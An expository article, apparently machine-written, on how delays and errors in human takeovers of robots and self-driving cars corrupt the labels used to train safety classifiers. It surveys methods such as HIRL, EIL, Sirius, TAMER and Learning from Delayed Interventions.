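# Errors in human takeover labels and what they do to learned safety classifiers

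## How human takeovers become training labels

Engineers often run a robot, a self-driving car or a game-playing program while a person watches, ready to stop it or take the controls. The person steps in when something looks wrong, and a log of these interventions can serve as training data for a classifier. Steps where the person intervened are labeled unsafe and the rest safe, and the trained classifier can later stop the machine on its own. Labeling takes little extra work, since somebody has to watch the machine anyway. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, lists human takeover as a safety mechanism for robots, along with constraints, monitoring and recovery. But the log records when the person intervened, which can differ from when the situation was dangerous.

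### The parts of the system

In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) trained a one-tenth-scale car to lap a rectangular course without hitting anything, while a person watched and could take control at any moment. The car's *state* at each time step is its position, heading and speed. An *action* is what the car does next. The controller picks one of 64 preset short paths, carries out the first steering command on that path, and then picks again. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. Policies are usually neural networks, but this one ranked the 64 paths by a weighted sum of features such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

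A *reward* is a number that scores each step, such as a small plus for every metre covered and a large minus for a crash. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Spencer and colleagues specified no reward and used the interventions instead. Researchers write a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, $(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{A},\mathcal{T},\mathcal{R},\gamma)$: the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, the reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less.

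A *classifier* sorts inputs into classes. The classifiers discussed here take a state and a proposed action and return a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the action is to be unsafe. A *blocker* is a classifier that stops any action scoring above a set threshold. The *overseer* is the person whose decisions the blocker imitates, and an *intervention* is any act by the overseer that stops or replaces what the system was about to do.

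### Blocking an action before it happens

The cleanest way to collect such labels is to have the overseer block actions by the learning program (the *agent*) before they take effect. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a grid of squares, some of them lava. When the agent tries to step into lava, the overseer blocks the action, tells the agent that it is still on the same square, and sends it a reward of −200 or worse. The agent never falls in, and it becomes less likely to try that step again.

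In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) turned the idea into Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL), a method for producing a blocker.

1. The overseer sees the current state $s$ and the action $a$ that the agent proposes, before the action takes effect.
2. If the action looks catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe action $a^*$ to the environment instead, and the agent gets a penalty $r^*$ in place of its normal reward. Otherwise the action goes through.
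3. The software stores the pair $(s,a)$ with a binary label, blocked or allowed.
4. The researchers train a classifier to reproduce these decisions, and test it on stored pairs that they held back from training.
5. They set the classifier's threshold very low, so that it stops anything doubtful, and then raise it until the agent has enough freedom to learn its task.
6. The overseer retires. The blocker screens every action from then on, and never stops doing so.

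For the model car, step 2 might mean that the policy selects an action that would cut a corner, the person blocks it, and the car brakes instead. Saunders and colleagues worked with Atari video games, where their blocker stopped every catastrophe in two simple games but not in a third. They let the overseer decide what counts as "catastrophic", which covers anything that person finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic in this sense, but driving slowly while learning is not.

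Two of the authors oversaw the agents themselves, for about four and a half hours per game, and slowed the games down so that they could judge every frame. These conditions were about as favourable for accurate labels as anyone could arrange, but Saunders and colleagues still found mistakes in the labels and corrected them by hand. The blocker received the game image together with the proposed action, so it judged the action as well as the situation. It did not learn which safe action to substitute. In Pong the researchers fixed the substitute in advance (move up), and in another game the agent had to choose again.

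The low threshold favours caution, whereas an earlier rule from Abel and colleagues favours letting actions through. Suppose the overseer has an estimate of the long-run value of each action, and that no estimate is off by more than $\beta$. If the overseer blocks only those actions whose estimate is more than $2\beta$ below the best estimate, the best action is never blocked, and no allowed action is more than $4\beta$ worse than the best. The guarantee depends on knowing $\beta$, and nobody has such a bound for a person watching a car.

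### Taking over a moving car

HIRL needs an environment that can wait while a person judges each step. Saunders and colleagues assumed that a person needs at least 0.1 seconds to process one observation, and their own average in Pong was 0.8 seconds. *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated robot arm that executes 20 control steps a second for a benchmark on learning from human takeovers. A person who took 0.8 seconds to judge one step would fall 16 steps behind that arm's controller.

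The overseer of a moving car watches how the drive is going, rather than ruling on single actions, and at some point grabs the wheel. This is a *takeover*, an intervention in which the overseer takes continuous control for a while. Unlike a block, which applies to one proposed action before it happens, a takeover applies to a moment, and someone must later decide which of the steps leading up to it to mark unsafe. Spencer and colleagues, for instance, divided each run into driving that was good enough, a bad stretch just before the takeover, and the person's own driving. The stretch marked unsafe is the *label window*. The engineer chooses its length, which the overseer never states.

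The absence of an intervention is also weaker evidence of approval in a car than in HIRL, where a person looked at each action before allowing it. A person who goes a minute without taking over the car may have approved of everything, seen a wobble and waited, or been looking at something else. Spencer and colleagues treat the lack of a takeover as approval.

Another difference is what the person can still prevent. Saunders and colleagues restricted their experiments to catastrophes that a last-moment correction can avert, which they called locally avoidable, and noted that driving has both kinds. A car that enters a bend too fast may be past saving several steps before it leaves the road. In that case, the action that should have been blocked came before the one during which the overseer reacted.

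Blocks and takeovers are both hard to check for errors because they prevent anyone from seeing what would have happened without them. For example, once a person brakes, nobody finds out whether the car would have hit the wall.

### Copying the recovery

Most research on takeovers uses them for imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's actions, rather than for training a blocker. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, fits the policy to recorded demonstrations. Its errors compound because a small mistake carries the car into a state the expert never visited, where the policy has no example to follow. An earlier algorithm, DAgger, addressed this by collecting the expert's actions in states the learner had reached. At each time step, a weighted coin toss decided whether the car executed the expert's action or the learner's.

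Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argued against letting a human driver's steering take effect only some of the time, because the driver feels a lag in the controls and starts to overcorrect. In their human-gated version, the person decides when to switch control, and this has become the basic loop for learning from takeovers. The learner, called the novice, drives while the expert watches. When the expert judges that the car has left the "permitted set" $\mathcal{P}$ of safe states, they take over, steer it back, and return control. The gate is $g(x_t)=\mathbb{1}[x_t\notin\mathcal{P}]$, which equals 1 when the state $x_t$ lies outside the set and 0 otherwise. Only the steps under the expert's control enter the training data. The researchers then retrain the novice on everything gathered so far and let it drive again.

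In their driving test, Kelly and colleagues used a real car among simulated obstacle vehicles. They began with 10,000 expert actions from ordinary demonstration, then ran five rounds that each added up to 2,000 more. The expert took over by turning a steering wheel and handed back control with a button.

The set $\mathcal{P}$ exists only in the expert's judgement, and the gate is defined as if the expert acts the instant the car leaves it. Kelly and colleagues conceded in a footnote that the method does not suit settings where a person cannot quickly spot and react to danger. Slow reactions could also distort the method's threshold for risky states. The novice was a group of neural networks, and the spread of their outputs gave a measure of "doubt". The researchers logged the doubt at every takeover and averaged the last quarter of the entries to get the threshold. The idea was that a later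 system could hand control to a more cautious controller when doubt rose above it. If the expert takes over late, the car is already further off course and the logged doubt is probably higher, which would make the threshold too lenient.

Besides providing labels for a classifier and actions to copy, takeover data can serve as a reward signal. *RLIF* (2023) derives the reward for reinforcement learning from the expert's decisions about when to intervene, so the policy learns to avoid provoking interventions. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) also treats the intervention as an implicit reward, but gives the person's corrections extra weight, on the reasoning that people step in where a robot arm has trouble with a narrow part of the task. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) add a bonus to the steps under human control. They had to keep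 that bonus from spreading back to the steps before the takeover, where it would have rewarded the actions that made the person step in. Since a takeover can be used to penalize the steps before it and reward the steps after it, the placement of the boundary between them matters.

### The true label and the recorded label

Let the true label $y_t$ be 1 if the action $a_t$ taken in state $s_t$ at step $t$ was dangerous and 0 if it was safe. Safety depends on this label, but the classifier is trained on the recorded label $\tilde{y}_t$, which is 1 if the overseer's behaviour led to an "unsafe" mark on that step.

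They can disagree in two ways. A *missed danger* (a false negative) is a dangerous step with the label safe, $y_t=1$ and $\tilde{y}_t=0$. A *false alarm* (a false positive) is a safe step with the label unsafe, $y_t=0$ and $\tilde{y}_t=1$. The same two words apply to a finished blocker, according to whether it lets a dangerous action through or stops a safe one. The gap between the labels is then a pair of error rates:

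$$m(s,a)=\Pr(\tilde{y}=0\mid y=1,s,a),\qquad f(s,a)=\Pr(\tilde{y}=1\mid y=0,s,a).$$

If $m$ and $f$ are the same in every situation, the errors are *random label noise*. If either is larger in some situations, such as a bend where low sun blinds the overseer, the noise is *situation-dependent*.

The exact step at which the true label changes from 0 to 1 can be hard to identify. This step is the *hazard onset*, the first at which the system's behaviour was dangerous, whether or not anyone noticed. Li and colleagues could replay recordings of a robot arm's failures, but they still had their annotator mark an interval rather than a single onset frame. The interval ran from the earliest frame at which the failure might have begun to a frame by which it had certainly occurred, and the annotator aimed for 10 to 40 frames, or half a second to two seconds. One person did all the marking, so it is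 unknown how closely two annotators would agree.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) writes the overseer's habits as a function $\phi(s,a)$, the probability of an intervention for a given state and action. When each label $\tilde{y}$ is the overseer's decision, as in HIRL, a classifier trained with enough data and the usual objective approaches $\phi(s,a)$. It therefore predicts what the overseer would do, which is the same as predicting danger only if $\phi$ is 1 wherever $y$ is 1 and 0 wherever $y$ is 0. Four things prevent this.

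People react late, so dangerous steps pass before the takeover. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path long before someone stops it from hitting a tree. People also differ in their *intervention threshold*, which is how bad things must look before they act, and the same person's threshold changes over time. When their attention lapses, they can miss a danger and not intervene at all. People also take over for reasons other than safety. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that they tend to do so when a robot stops making progress, and *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) uses drivers' reactions to learn what pleases them rather than what endangers them.

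Overseers miss dangers when their attention lapses, and they create false alarms when they take over for reasons other than danger. Delayed takeovers can cause either error, depending on the label window, and so can shifting thresholds for taking over, depending on how strict the overseer was that day.

Missing a danger is a worse error for a blocker than raising a false alarm, which only makes the car brake unnecessarily. A missed danger leads to a crash, because no one is left to catch it once the overseer has retired. Even a blocker that misses only 1% of dangerous actions will let through about ten if the policy proposes a thousand of them. The problem is worse when the policy is still in training, because it may stumble on a dangerous action that the blocker misses, earn reward from it, and repeat it. Saunders and colleagues therefore say to start with a very low threshold and accept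 more false alarms.

However, false alarms also do harm. A car that brakes at every proposed action learns nothing, and false "unsafe" labels can easily outnumber true ones in the training data. In the Pong run, the overseer labelled 120 catastrophes among roughly 20,000 observations. Had the overseer wrongly blocked just 1% of the safe ones, the data would have held about 200 false "unsafe" labels against 120 true ones. A low threshold can recover a danger at which the overseer intervened only some of the time, because $\phi$ is still above zero. But if overseers never intervened, every label is "safe", and a lower threshold will not find the danger unless the classifier generalises from similar cases that are labelled correctly.

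## How late takeovers put labels on the wrong steps

Suppose a self-driving car starts to drift towards a parked van, and the overseer takes the wheel 1.2 seconds after the hazard begins. This delay has several parts, some of which vary a lot, so an engineer can't correct the labels by measuring it once and shifting every label by that amount.

### The parts of the delay

Let $D$ be the time from the hazard onset to the recorded takeover:

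$$D=d_{\text{visible}}+d_{\text{notice}}+d_{\text{decide}}+d_{\text{move}}+d_{\text{register}}.$$

The term $d_{\text{visible}}$ is the time before anyone could see the error. A slightly wrong steering angle looks normal for the first few steps, and Zhu and colleagues point out that some small errors become apparent only after they accumulate. Once the error is visible, the person still has to notice it, which depends on where they are looking.

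Deciding to take over can take much longer than noticing a problem, because it includes waiting on purpose. Zhu and colleagues had people supervise simulated cars on a highway, at a roundabout and at an intersection, and late takeovers happened without any prompting. Sometimes the overseer failed to react in time. Other times the overseer could see the car slowly going wrong and may have held back to see whether it would recover. Some of these takeovers came too late to prevent the crash. Quicker reflexes would not shorten a deliberate delay, since the overseer has already seen the problem.

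A driver who has been sitting back must then return their hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals before steering or braking.

Finally, the interface has to register the input. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), a person supervises a robot arm with a many-fingered hand and uses a foot pedal to switch control between robot and human. The pedal's position labels every step as intervention or no intervention. These labels show clearly who was in control, but the intervention label still begins only when the person presses the pedal, however long ago they saw the problem. To keep the robot's hand from jerking at the switch, the software starts from the hand's current pose and adds only the movements the person's glove makes after that. The first steps under human control may therefore still hold the fingers in the pose that made the person step in.

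For the drifting car, the 1.2 seconds might divide into 0.2 seconds before the drift is visible, 0.2 to notice it, 0.4 to decide, 0.3 to move and 0.1 for the software to register the turn of the wheel. These numbers are invented, but the split matters because most published measurements leave out the first two parts.

### How long people take

The best-known figures from real roads come from California, where companies testing self-driving cars had to file yearly reports on *disengagements*, the moments when control passes from the software to the driver. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the reports for September 2014 to November 2015. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz had given exact reaction times. After a system failure, Google's drivers took a mean of 0.83 seconds to react (165 cases, standard deviation 0.53 seconds), and Mercedes-Benz's took 0.84 seconds (487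 cases, standard deviation 0.90 seconds).

These are responses to an alarm. California's rule started the clock when the car alerted the driver to a technology failure and stopped it when the driver had manual control. Dixit and colleagues note that this leaves out the time needed to perceive the problem. The drivers were also trained for the job and told to stay alert. Their average is almost the same as the 0.82 seconds that an earlier study found for braking in test vehicles. This average is probably best read as the time a prepared person needs to act on a signal.

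Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, extended the analysis to November 2016 and more manufacturers. They found an average reaction time of 0.85 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses. (One Volkswagen entry was close to four hours, which they suspected was an error.) They stress that the time a driver takes to detect a fault counts as well as the time to react to it, and give a crash as an example. A prototype from Waymo, Google's self-driving project, had decided to yield to a pedestrian but did not stop. The driver took over as a precaution and braked, and a car changing lanes behind ran into the back of the prototype. They attribute the crash to the short time that remained once the driver had detected the fault.

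In their breakdown, drivers started about half of the disengagements at Waymo and 53% of those at Mercedes-Benz themselves, without a prompt from the car. The alarm figures leave out these takeovers, which are the ones that resemble training labels, and California's definition gives them no starting point from which to measure a delay. Newer reports are unlikely to help, because manufacturers had to provide reaction times in early versions of the report, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019), which analysed the times reported from 2015 through 2017.

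Experiments cover a wider range of drivers. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Most of these times are also responses to an alarm. In 486 of the 520 conditions, the car issued a takeover request, such as a tone or a vibrating seat, and the mean time was 2.75 seconds. In the other 34, the driver had to respond to an event on the road without a request, and the mean was 2.40 seconds. However, when Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study, a request shortened the takeover by 0.58 seconds on average. The overall mean was probably lower without a request because experimenters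 tended to leave it out when testing partial automation, where drivers have to watch the road anyway.

The 34 conditions without a request come closest to what an overseer does, but the experimenter still needs a definite event to start timing from, such as a stationary car coming into view. A policy that gradually steers off course may provide no such event. The 2.40-second figure may therefore leave out much of $d_{\text{visible}}$, and it is little help in estimating how long an overseer would wait for a car to correct itself.

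The delay also depends on the situation. In the meta-analysis, takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent scenarios and 3.95 seconds in low-urgency ones. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025), a systematic review, cites the same meta-analysis for the finding that drivers with more time generally take longer and perform the takeover better. Taking longer is sensible when there is time, but it makes the labels harder to correct because the errors vary with the situation. A sudden hazard may lead to a prompt takeover and a few wrong labels, while a slow one leaves a longer stretch of steps whose labels are in doubt. Some of those steps may have been harmless, though, since a driver with 15 seconds to spare is in no danger during the first three.

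Recent work on learning from takeovers still does not give the delays in seconds. Zhu and colleagues asked their overseers to rate how late each takeover was on a four-level scale, and their correction method, Learning from Delayed Interventions, uses these ratings. The levels describe how serious the situation had become, so they cannot be converted directly into a number of steps.

### Turning seconds into labels

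Suppose the drifting car records ten steps per second, the hazard begins at 5.0 seconds, and the human takes over at 6.2 seconds. Twelve dangerous steps come before the takeover, and the label window determines how many of them get the right label.

| Steps marked unsafe before the takeover | Dangerous steps marked safe | Safe steps marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None (only the takeover step itself) | 12 | 0 |
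| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 8 |

With a delay of $D$ steps and a window of $w$ steps, each takeover produces $\max(0,D-w)$ missed dangers and $\max(0,w-D)$ false alarms. An engineer who took California's 0.83 seconds as the delay would choose the 8-step window and miss the four steps from 5.0 to 5.3 seconds. In the invented split, these steps passed before the driver noticed anything. Using the simulator average of 2.72 seconds would give a 27-step window and 15 false alarms.

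The four missed steps matter most to a blocker because they are the earliest. At 5.0 seconds a small correction might be enough, but by 5.4 seconds the car may need to brake hard. These labels train a classifier to treat the start of the drift as acceptable.

The 12-step window labels every step correctly only because the example has a single takeover. Suppose there are two, with delays of 6 and 18 steps. The average is still 12, but a 12-step window now marks six safe steps as unsafe in the first case and misses six dangerous steps in the second. No fixed window can label both cases correctly. The problem is likely to be worse for slow overseers, because Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer (a correlation of 0.82).

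If the engineer has to live with a fixed window, its best length depends on how costly each error is. Let a missed danger cost $c_m$ and a false alarm cost $c_f$. Adding one more step to the window prevents a missed danger whenever the delay is longer than the window, and otherwise creates a false alarm. The total cost is lowest when

$$\Pr(D\le w)=\frac{c_m}{c_m+c_f}.$$

If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the window should be long enough to cover 90% of delays. A window based on the average delay would usually be too short. Applying this rule requires knowing the distribution of delays for unannounced errors on the system in question, which the driving studies do not provide. The rule also assumes that delays are never negative, but a cautious overseer sometimes takes over before anything dangerous has happened. Every step marked unsafe before such a takeover is a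 false alarm.

### The labelling rule in Expert Intervention Learning

The model-car project described earlier shows how a window enters the training itself. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), introduced the labelling rule of Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), and kept it in the later journal paper. It sorts the steps of a run into three overlapping groups:

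- **Good enough:** the first $1-\alpha_L$ of the learner's driving, where the overseer let it continue.
- **Bad:** the last $\alpha_L$ of the learner's driving before the takeover, and optionally the first $\alpha_E$ of the human's driving, when the car may still be in trouble.
- **Intervention:** every step under human control.

The fractions $\alpha_L$ and $\alpha_E$ set the label window. If the learner drives for 60 steps before the takeover and $\alpha_L$ is 0.25, the last 15 steps are labeled bad and the first 45 are labeled good enough.

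EIL then fits a score function $Q_\theta(s,a)$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights and a higher score means a worse action. The policy always picks the action with the lowest score. Each group of steps places a constraint on the function, with $B$ as the dividing line between acceptable and unacceptable scores:

$$\begin{aligned}
Q_\theta(s,a)&\le B &&\text{if the step is good enough,}\\
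Q_\theta(s,a)&> B &&\text{if the step is bad,}\\
Q_\theta(s,a)&< Q_\theta(s,a')\ \text{for every other action } a' &&\text{if the human was driving.}
\end{aligned}$$

A step can be both bad and an intervention because the first two constraints are absolute and the third is relative. When a human has just taken over a car that is heading for a wall, even the best available action may score above $B$, but it should still score lower than the alternatives.

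Training usually cannot satisfy every constraint, so it penalizes each violation in proportion to its size. The penalty is $\max(0,Q_\theta(s,a)-B)$ for a good-enough step and $\max(0,B-Q_\theta(s,a))$ for a bad step. Intervention steps add a similar penalty whenever the human's action scores worse than an alternative.

When a takeover is late, these penalties train the score function to rate dangerous steps as less dangerous. Suppose the score function already rates the step at 5.1 seconds in the example as dangerous, 3 points above $B$. With an 8-step window, the step counts as good enough, so it incurs a penalty of 3, and training pushes its score down towards the acceptable range. Leaving the step out of the data would have done less harm.

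Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps before each takeover, about 3 metres of driving, as bad. They chose 15 because the car's preset paths reached 15 steps ahead, so by the time the car got into a bad state, it had typically been planning to go there for 15 steps. They treated this horizon as the main consideration because they judged it to be much longer than the overseer's reaction time. They set $\alpha_E$ to zero because they reasoned that a skilled driver recovers quickly.

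The reasoning makes sense for their car, because an action there is an entire path, and a path that ends in a wall is a bad choice even if its first steering command is harmless. The reasoning does not carry over to a policy that outputs only the next steering angle, because several of the same 15 steps could have been safe. The window also covers the overseer's delay only if that delay is shorter than the planning horizon. Spencer and colleagues say that the best values depend on the human as well as the robot, and that a poor choice gradually lowers EIL's performance to that of HG-DAgger, which ignores the steps before a takeover.

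On the physical car, labelling those steps made the driving smoother but did not speed up learning. EIL needed 311 steps of human driving before the car consistently made a right turn without a collision, compared with 223 for HG-DAgger. But the HG-DAgger policy weaved, and it scored 0.0217 on a measure of jerkiness, compared with 0.0135 for EIL. It had learned mostly from recoveries, which are jerky, and had no examples of the calm driving in which the overseer did not intervene.

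With later takeovers, the rule did not always work. Zhu and colleagues tested EIL with windows of 5 and 30 steps on their simulated-road data. It did poorly when they marked everything in the 30-step window as bad or everything outside the bad window as good. They concluded that the 30 steps were a mix of good and bad, and ended up counting only steps outside that window as good. Even so, every EIL run on the highway crashed or otherwise ended early, compared with 85% of HG-DAgger runs. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to EIL treating dangerous steps as good because nobody had intervened yet, which made it underestimate risk. EIL did slightly better than HG-DAgger at the roundabout and the intersection, so the highway result does not show that pre-takeover labels are always harmful.

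### Giving doubtful steps less weight

A learner does not have to treat the steps before a takeover as examples of what to avoid. It can simply pay less attention to them. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, took this approach with Sirius, a system in which a person monitors a robot arm at work and takes over when it needs help. Sirius sorts its data into human demonstrations, ordinary robot steps, interventions and *pre-interventions*, the robot's steps just before a takeover. It then trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, but with a different weight for each class:

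$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[w(s,a)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the stored data, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$, and $w(s,a)$ is the weight. Intervention steps get a high weight because they show what to do where the robot struggles. Pre-intervention steps get a low weight because the takeover suggests the robot was making a mistake.

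Sirius still needs a boundary between ordinary and pre-intervention steps, but a window that is too long does less damage than it does in EIL. The policy loses some good examples, and there are usually plenty of other ordinary robot steps, whereas EIL would train the policy to avoid those good steps. If the window is too short, Sirius copies the robot's early mistakes at the normal weight. In the drifting-car example with an 8-step window, it would imitate the first four steps of the drift.

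Liu and colleagues report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the best earlier methods. Those gains come from the whole system, including the extra weight on interventions, so they do not show how much the pre-intervention class contributed. The approach also has limited use for a blocker, because a classifier needs examples of both classes, whereas a policy can learn from good examples alone. Giving the steps before a takeover a low weight removes much of the classifier's evidence about how danger begins.

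### Could late takeovers be useful?

Some lateness arguably helps. An overseer who steps in at the first wobble keeps the car close to the ideal path, so the policy gets no examples of getting out of serious trouble. A late takeover starts from a worse position and demonstrates a harder recovery. The delay may therefore act like noise that adds variety to the data and makes the policy more robust. EIL's simulations with strict and lenient overseers give this idea some support, since a very strict overseer slowed learning.

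Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of delay on Humanoid, a simulated human-like body controlled by a policy. The task is too hard for a person to take over, so they used an expert policy as the overseer. The expert took control when the squared difference between its action and the learner's, summed over recent steps, passed a threshold. Raising the threshold made the takeovers later. The researchers then trained HG-DAgger on equal-sized sets of expert data with different average delays. The ± figures are one standard deviation.

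| Average delay in the data | Reward | Termination figure |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4165 ± 194 | 2.14 ± 0.72 |
| Average | 3714 ± 310 | 4.33 ± 1.79 |
| High | 3343 ± 323 | 6.69 ± 1.89 |

Reward fell by about a fifth from low to high delay, and the termination figure roughly tripled. Zhu and colleagues give no unit for terminations on this task. The figures are too large to be the 0-to-1 rate reported for the simulated roads and may be percentages or counts, so only the comparison between rows is safe to use.

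HG-DAgger does not use the steps before a takeover, so wrong labels on those steps cannot explain the drop. The more likely cause is that the late data contained many rescues and few early corrections, so the policy learned to recover from a near-fall but not to avoid one. A method that uses a label window would have both this problem and mislabelled steps.

The result is fairly strong evidence, at least in imitation learning, that variety does not make up for lateness, since even the middle level of delay was worse than the low one. However, because the datasets were the same size, late takeovers replaced early ones. A policy might still benefit from a few late recoveries added to a full set of early corrections, which this comparison did not test. The simulated overseer also measured every error perfectly and was late because it tolerated more error before acting, so it was more like a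 person who waits to see whether the robot recovers than one who is slow to notice.

Late takeovers are easier to justify in reinforcement learning, where the policy also learns from the reward it earns on its own. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of interventions strongly affected how well robots learned, and that in uncertain situations, letting the robot explore within safety limits often worked better than frequent guidance. This finding comes from experience running the experiments, not from a controlled comparison. It led to a written procedure in which the operator completes the task for the robot in the first three to five attempts and then stops helping. If the robot goes badly off course, the operator lets it continue until time runs out, and gives another full demonstration only after five failures in a row.

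A robot that fails on its own under this procedure gets a low reward, which helps train the policy. But if someone later used the same log to train a blocker, every step of those failed attempts would be labeled safe because no takeover occurred. The operator saw the robot go wrong but followed instructions not to intervene. No label window can recover those errors, because there is no takeover to count back from.

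## Methods that infer when the error began

A fixed label window mislabels some data because the delay between the start of an error and the takeover varies. An early alternative comes from research on training agents with praise and criticism, where people's button presses also lag the behaviour they are judging.

### Spreading the blame over earlier steps

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, in which a person watches an agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. TAMER fits a function $\hat{H}(s,a)$ to predict this feedback, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. In Tetris the agent made less than one move a second, so trainers could judge each move separately. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out, the agent acted about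 every 0.15 seconds, too fast for trainers to judge each action.

Knox and Stone therefore treated the delay as random, with a probability density $f(x)$ over the number of seconds $x$ between the behaviour and the key press. A step that began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it gets the credit

$$c_i=\int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx,$$

which is the probability that the person was reacting to that step. The credits add up to 1. The density is zero below 0.2 seconds, on the assumption that nobody responds faster, and for Mountain Car it was uniform between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If the press comes just as a step ends, the last four steps get credits of 0, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375, counting backwards. The software adds up the features of these steps, weighted by credit, predicts the feedback from the total, and adjusts $\hat{H}$ according to the error.

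*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the simple model with a neural network that reads game images, and widened the density to a uniform one between 0.2 and 4 seconds. With 15 minutes of feedback, people trained an agent to play an Atari bowling game, often better than they could play it themselves.

Neither density fits the drifting car from the last section, which records ten steps a second. The car becomes dangerous at 5.0 seconds, and the overseer takes over at 6.2. The Mountain Car density would put all the blame on the four dangerous steps between 5.6 and 6.0 seconds and none on the six before them, when the drift began. The Deep TAMER density would spread the blame over the 38 steps between 2.2 and 6.0 seconds, only 10 of which were dangerous.

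Knox and Stone also assume that each key press refers to a single step, and they accept that this will sometimes be wrong. Danger usually lasts from the hazard onset until the takeover, so a blocker needs a different quantity. A step $u$ seconds before the takeover was dangerous if the delay $D$ was at least that long:

$$\Pr(y=1)=\Pr(D\ge u).$$

If delays are spread evenly between 0.2 and 4 seconds, a step one second before the takeover has a 79% chance of being dangerous, and a step three seconds before has a 26% chance. A classifier can train on these probabilities instead of hard labels. The engineer then doesn't have to pick a window, but still has to know how delays are distributed. This method also assigns the same probabilities to a prompt takeover as to a slow one.

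TAMER uses a more cautious rule for silence than most takeover methods. If the person presses nothing, the software makes no update, because the person may have stopped paying attention or left satisfied with the result. EIL, in contrast, counts silence as approval during training.

### Moving the correction back in time

A technique called backtracking changes the recorded actions rather than the safety labels. It assumes that the overseer reacted an unknown number of steps late. The software keeps the last $M$ steps in a queue, and at a takeover it interpolates between the action the car took $M$ steps earlier and the overseer's first action. Suppose the car was steering straight four steps ago and the overseer now steers left by 0.4. Linear interpolation changes the three steps in between to left turns of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, as if the correction had begun earlier.

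Backtracking is used with a two-level policy. The upper level predicts a *sub-goal*, the state the car should reach five steps later (1.25 seconds at four steps a second), and the lower level picks the action that leads there. In training, the sub-goal is the state the car actually reached five steps later. If the overseer takes over three steps after the hazard begins, the sub-goal for the first dangerous step is two steps into the recovery, so the delay does less harm. With the drifting car's delay of 1.2 seconds, almost none of the recovery would fall within those five steps.

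In the CARLA driving simulator, on a town map with 80 other vehicles, each technique lengthened the drives between interventions, and combining them gave the longest drives in both time and distance. However, the procedure still uses a fixed window $M$ and does not estimate the delay of each takeover. The interpolated actions are guesses that nobody actually drove, and they do not directly identify which steps were unsafe.

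### Comparing stretches of driving

Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), the method that Zhu and colleagues proposed, uses information about each takeover. It rests on a model of the overseer, who has a private sense of how bad each step is, written as a cost $c^*(s,a)$. They add up the cost of recent steps and take over when

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t}c^*(s_i,a_i)>\alpha.$$

Here $w$ is the number of steps the overseer looks back, for example 30, and $\alpha$ is their tolerance. Suppose the drifting car's dangerous steps have costs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. An overseer with a tolerance of 2 takes over at the sixth step, when the total reaches 2.1. One with a tolerance of 6 waits until the eleventh. A sudden swerve with a cost of 7 would make either overseer take over at once.

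A log shows neither the costs nor the tolerance, so after each takeover Zhu and colleagues asked the overseer which of four descriptions fitted:

1. The car had made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly or straying a little from its best path.
2. The car would have crashed within 10 steps, had slowed down a lot, or had missed a clear chance to complete its task.
3. The run would have ended without immediate action.
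4. The car had already crashed, or the overseer took over too late to save it.

The answer serves as $\alpha$. Zhu and colleagues kept the scale coarse because people are often inaccurate when they give exact numbers. They note that overseers could also rate the takeovers after all the driving is over.

The software then cuts the recordings into segments of $w$ steps and compares them in pairs. Segment $i$ counts as costlier than segment $j$ if $i$ ended in a takeover, $j$ did not, and $\alpha_i\ge\alpha_j$. The rule follows from the model of the overseer. Writing $C^*$ for a segment's total cost,

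$$C^*_i>\alpha_i\ge\alpha_j\ge C^*_j.$$

If the takeover came at a lower tolerance than the quiet segment, the rule supports no conclusion. An overseer with a tolerance of 3 might have allowed worse driving than what made them step in at a tolerance of 1. EIL would have marked that quiet segment as good.

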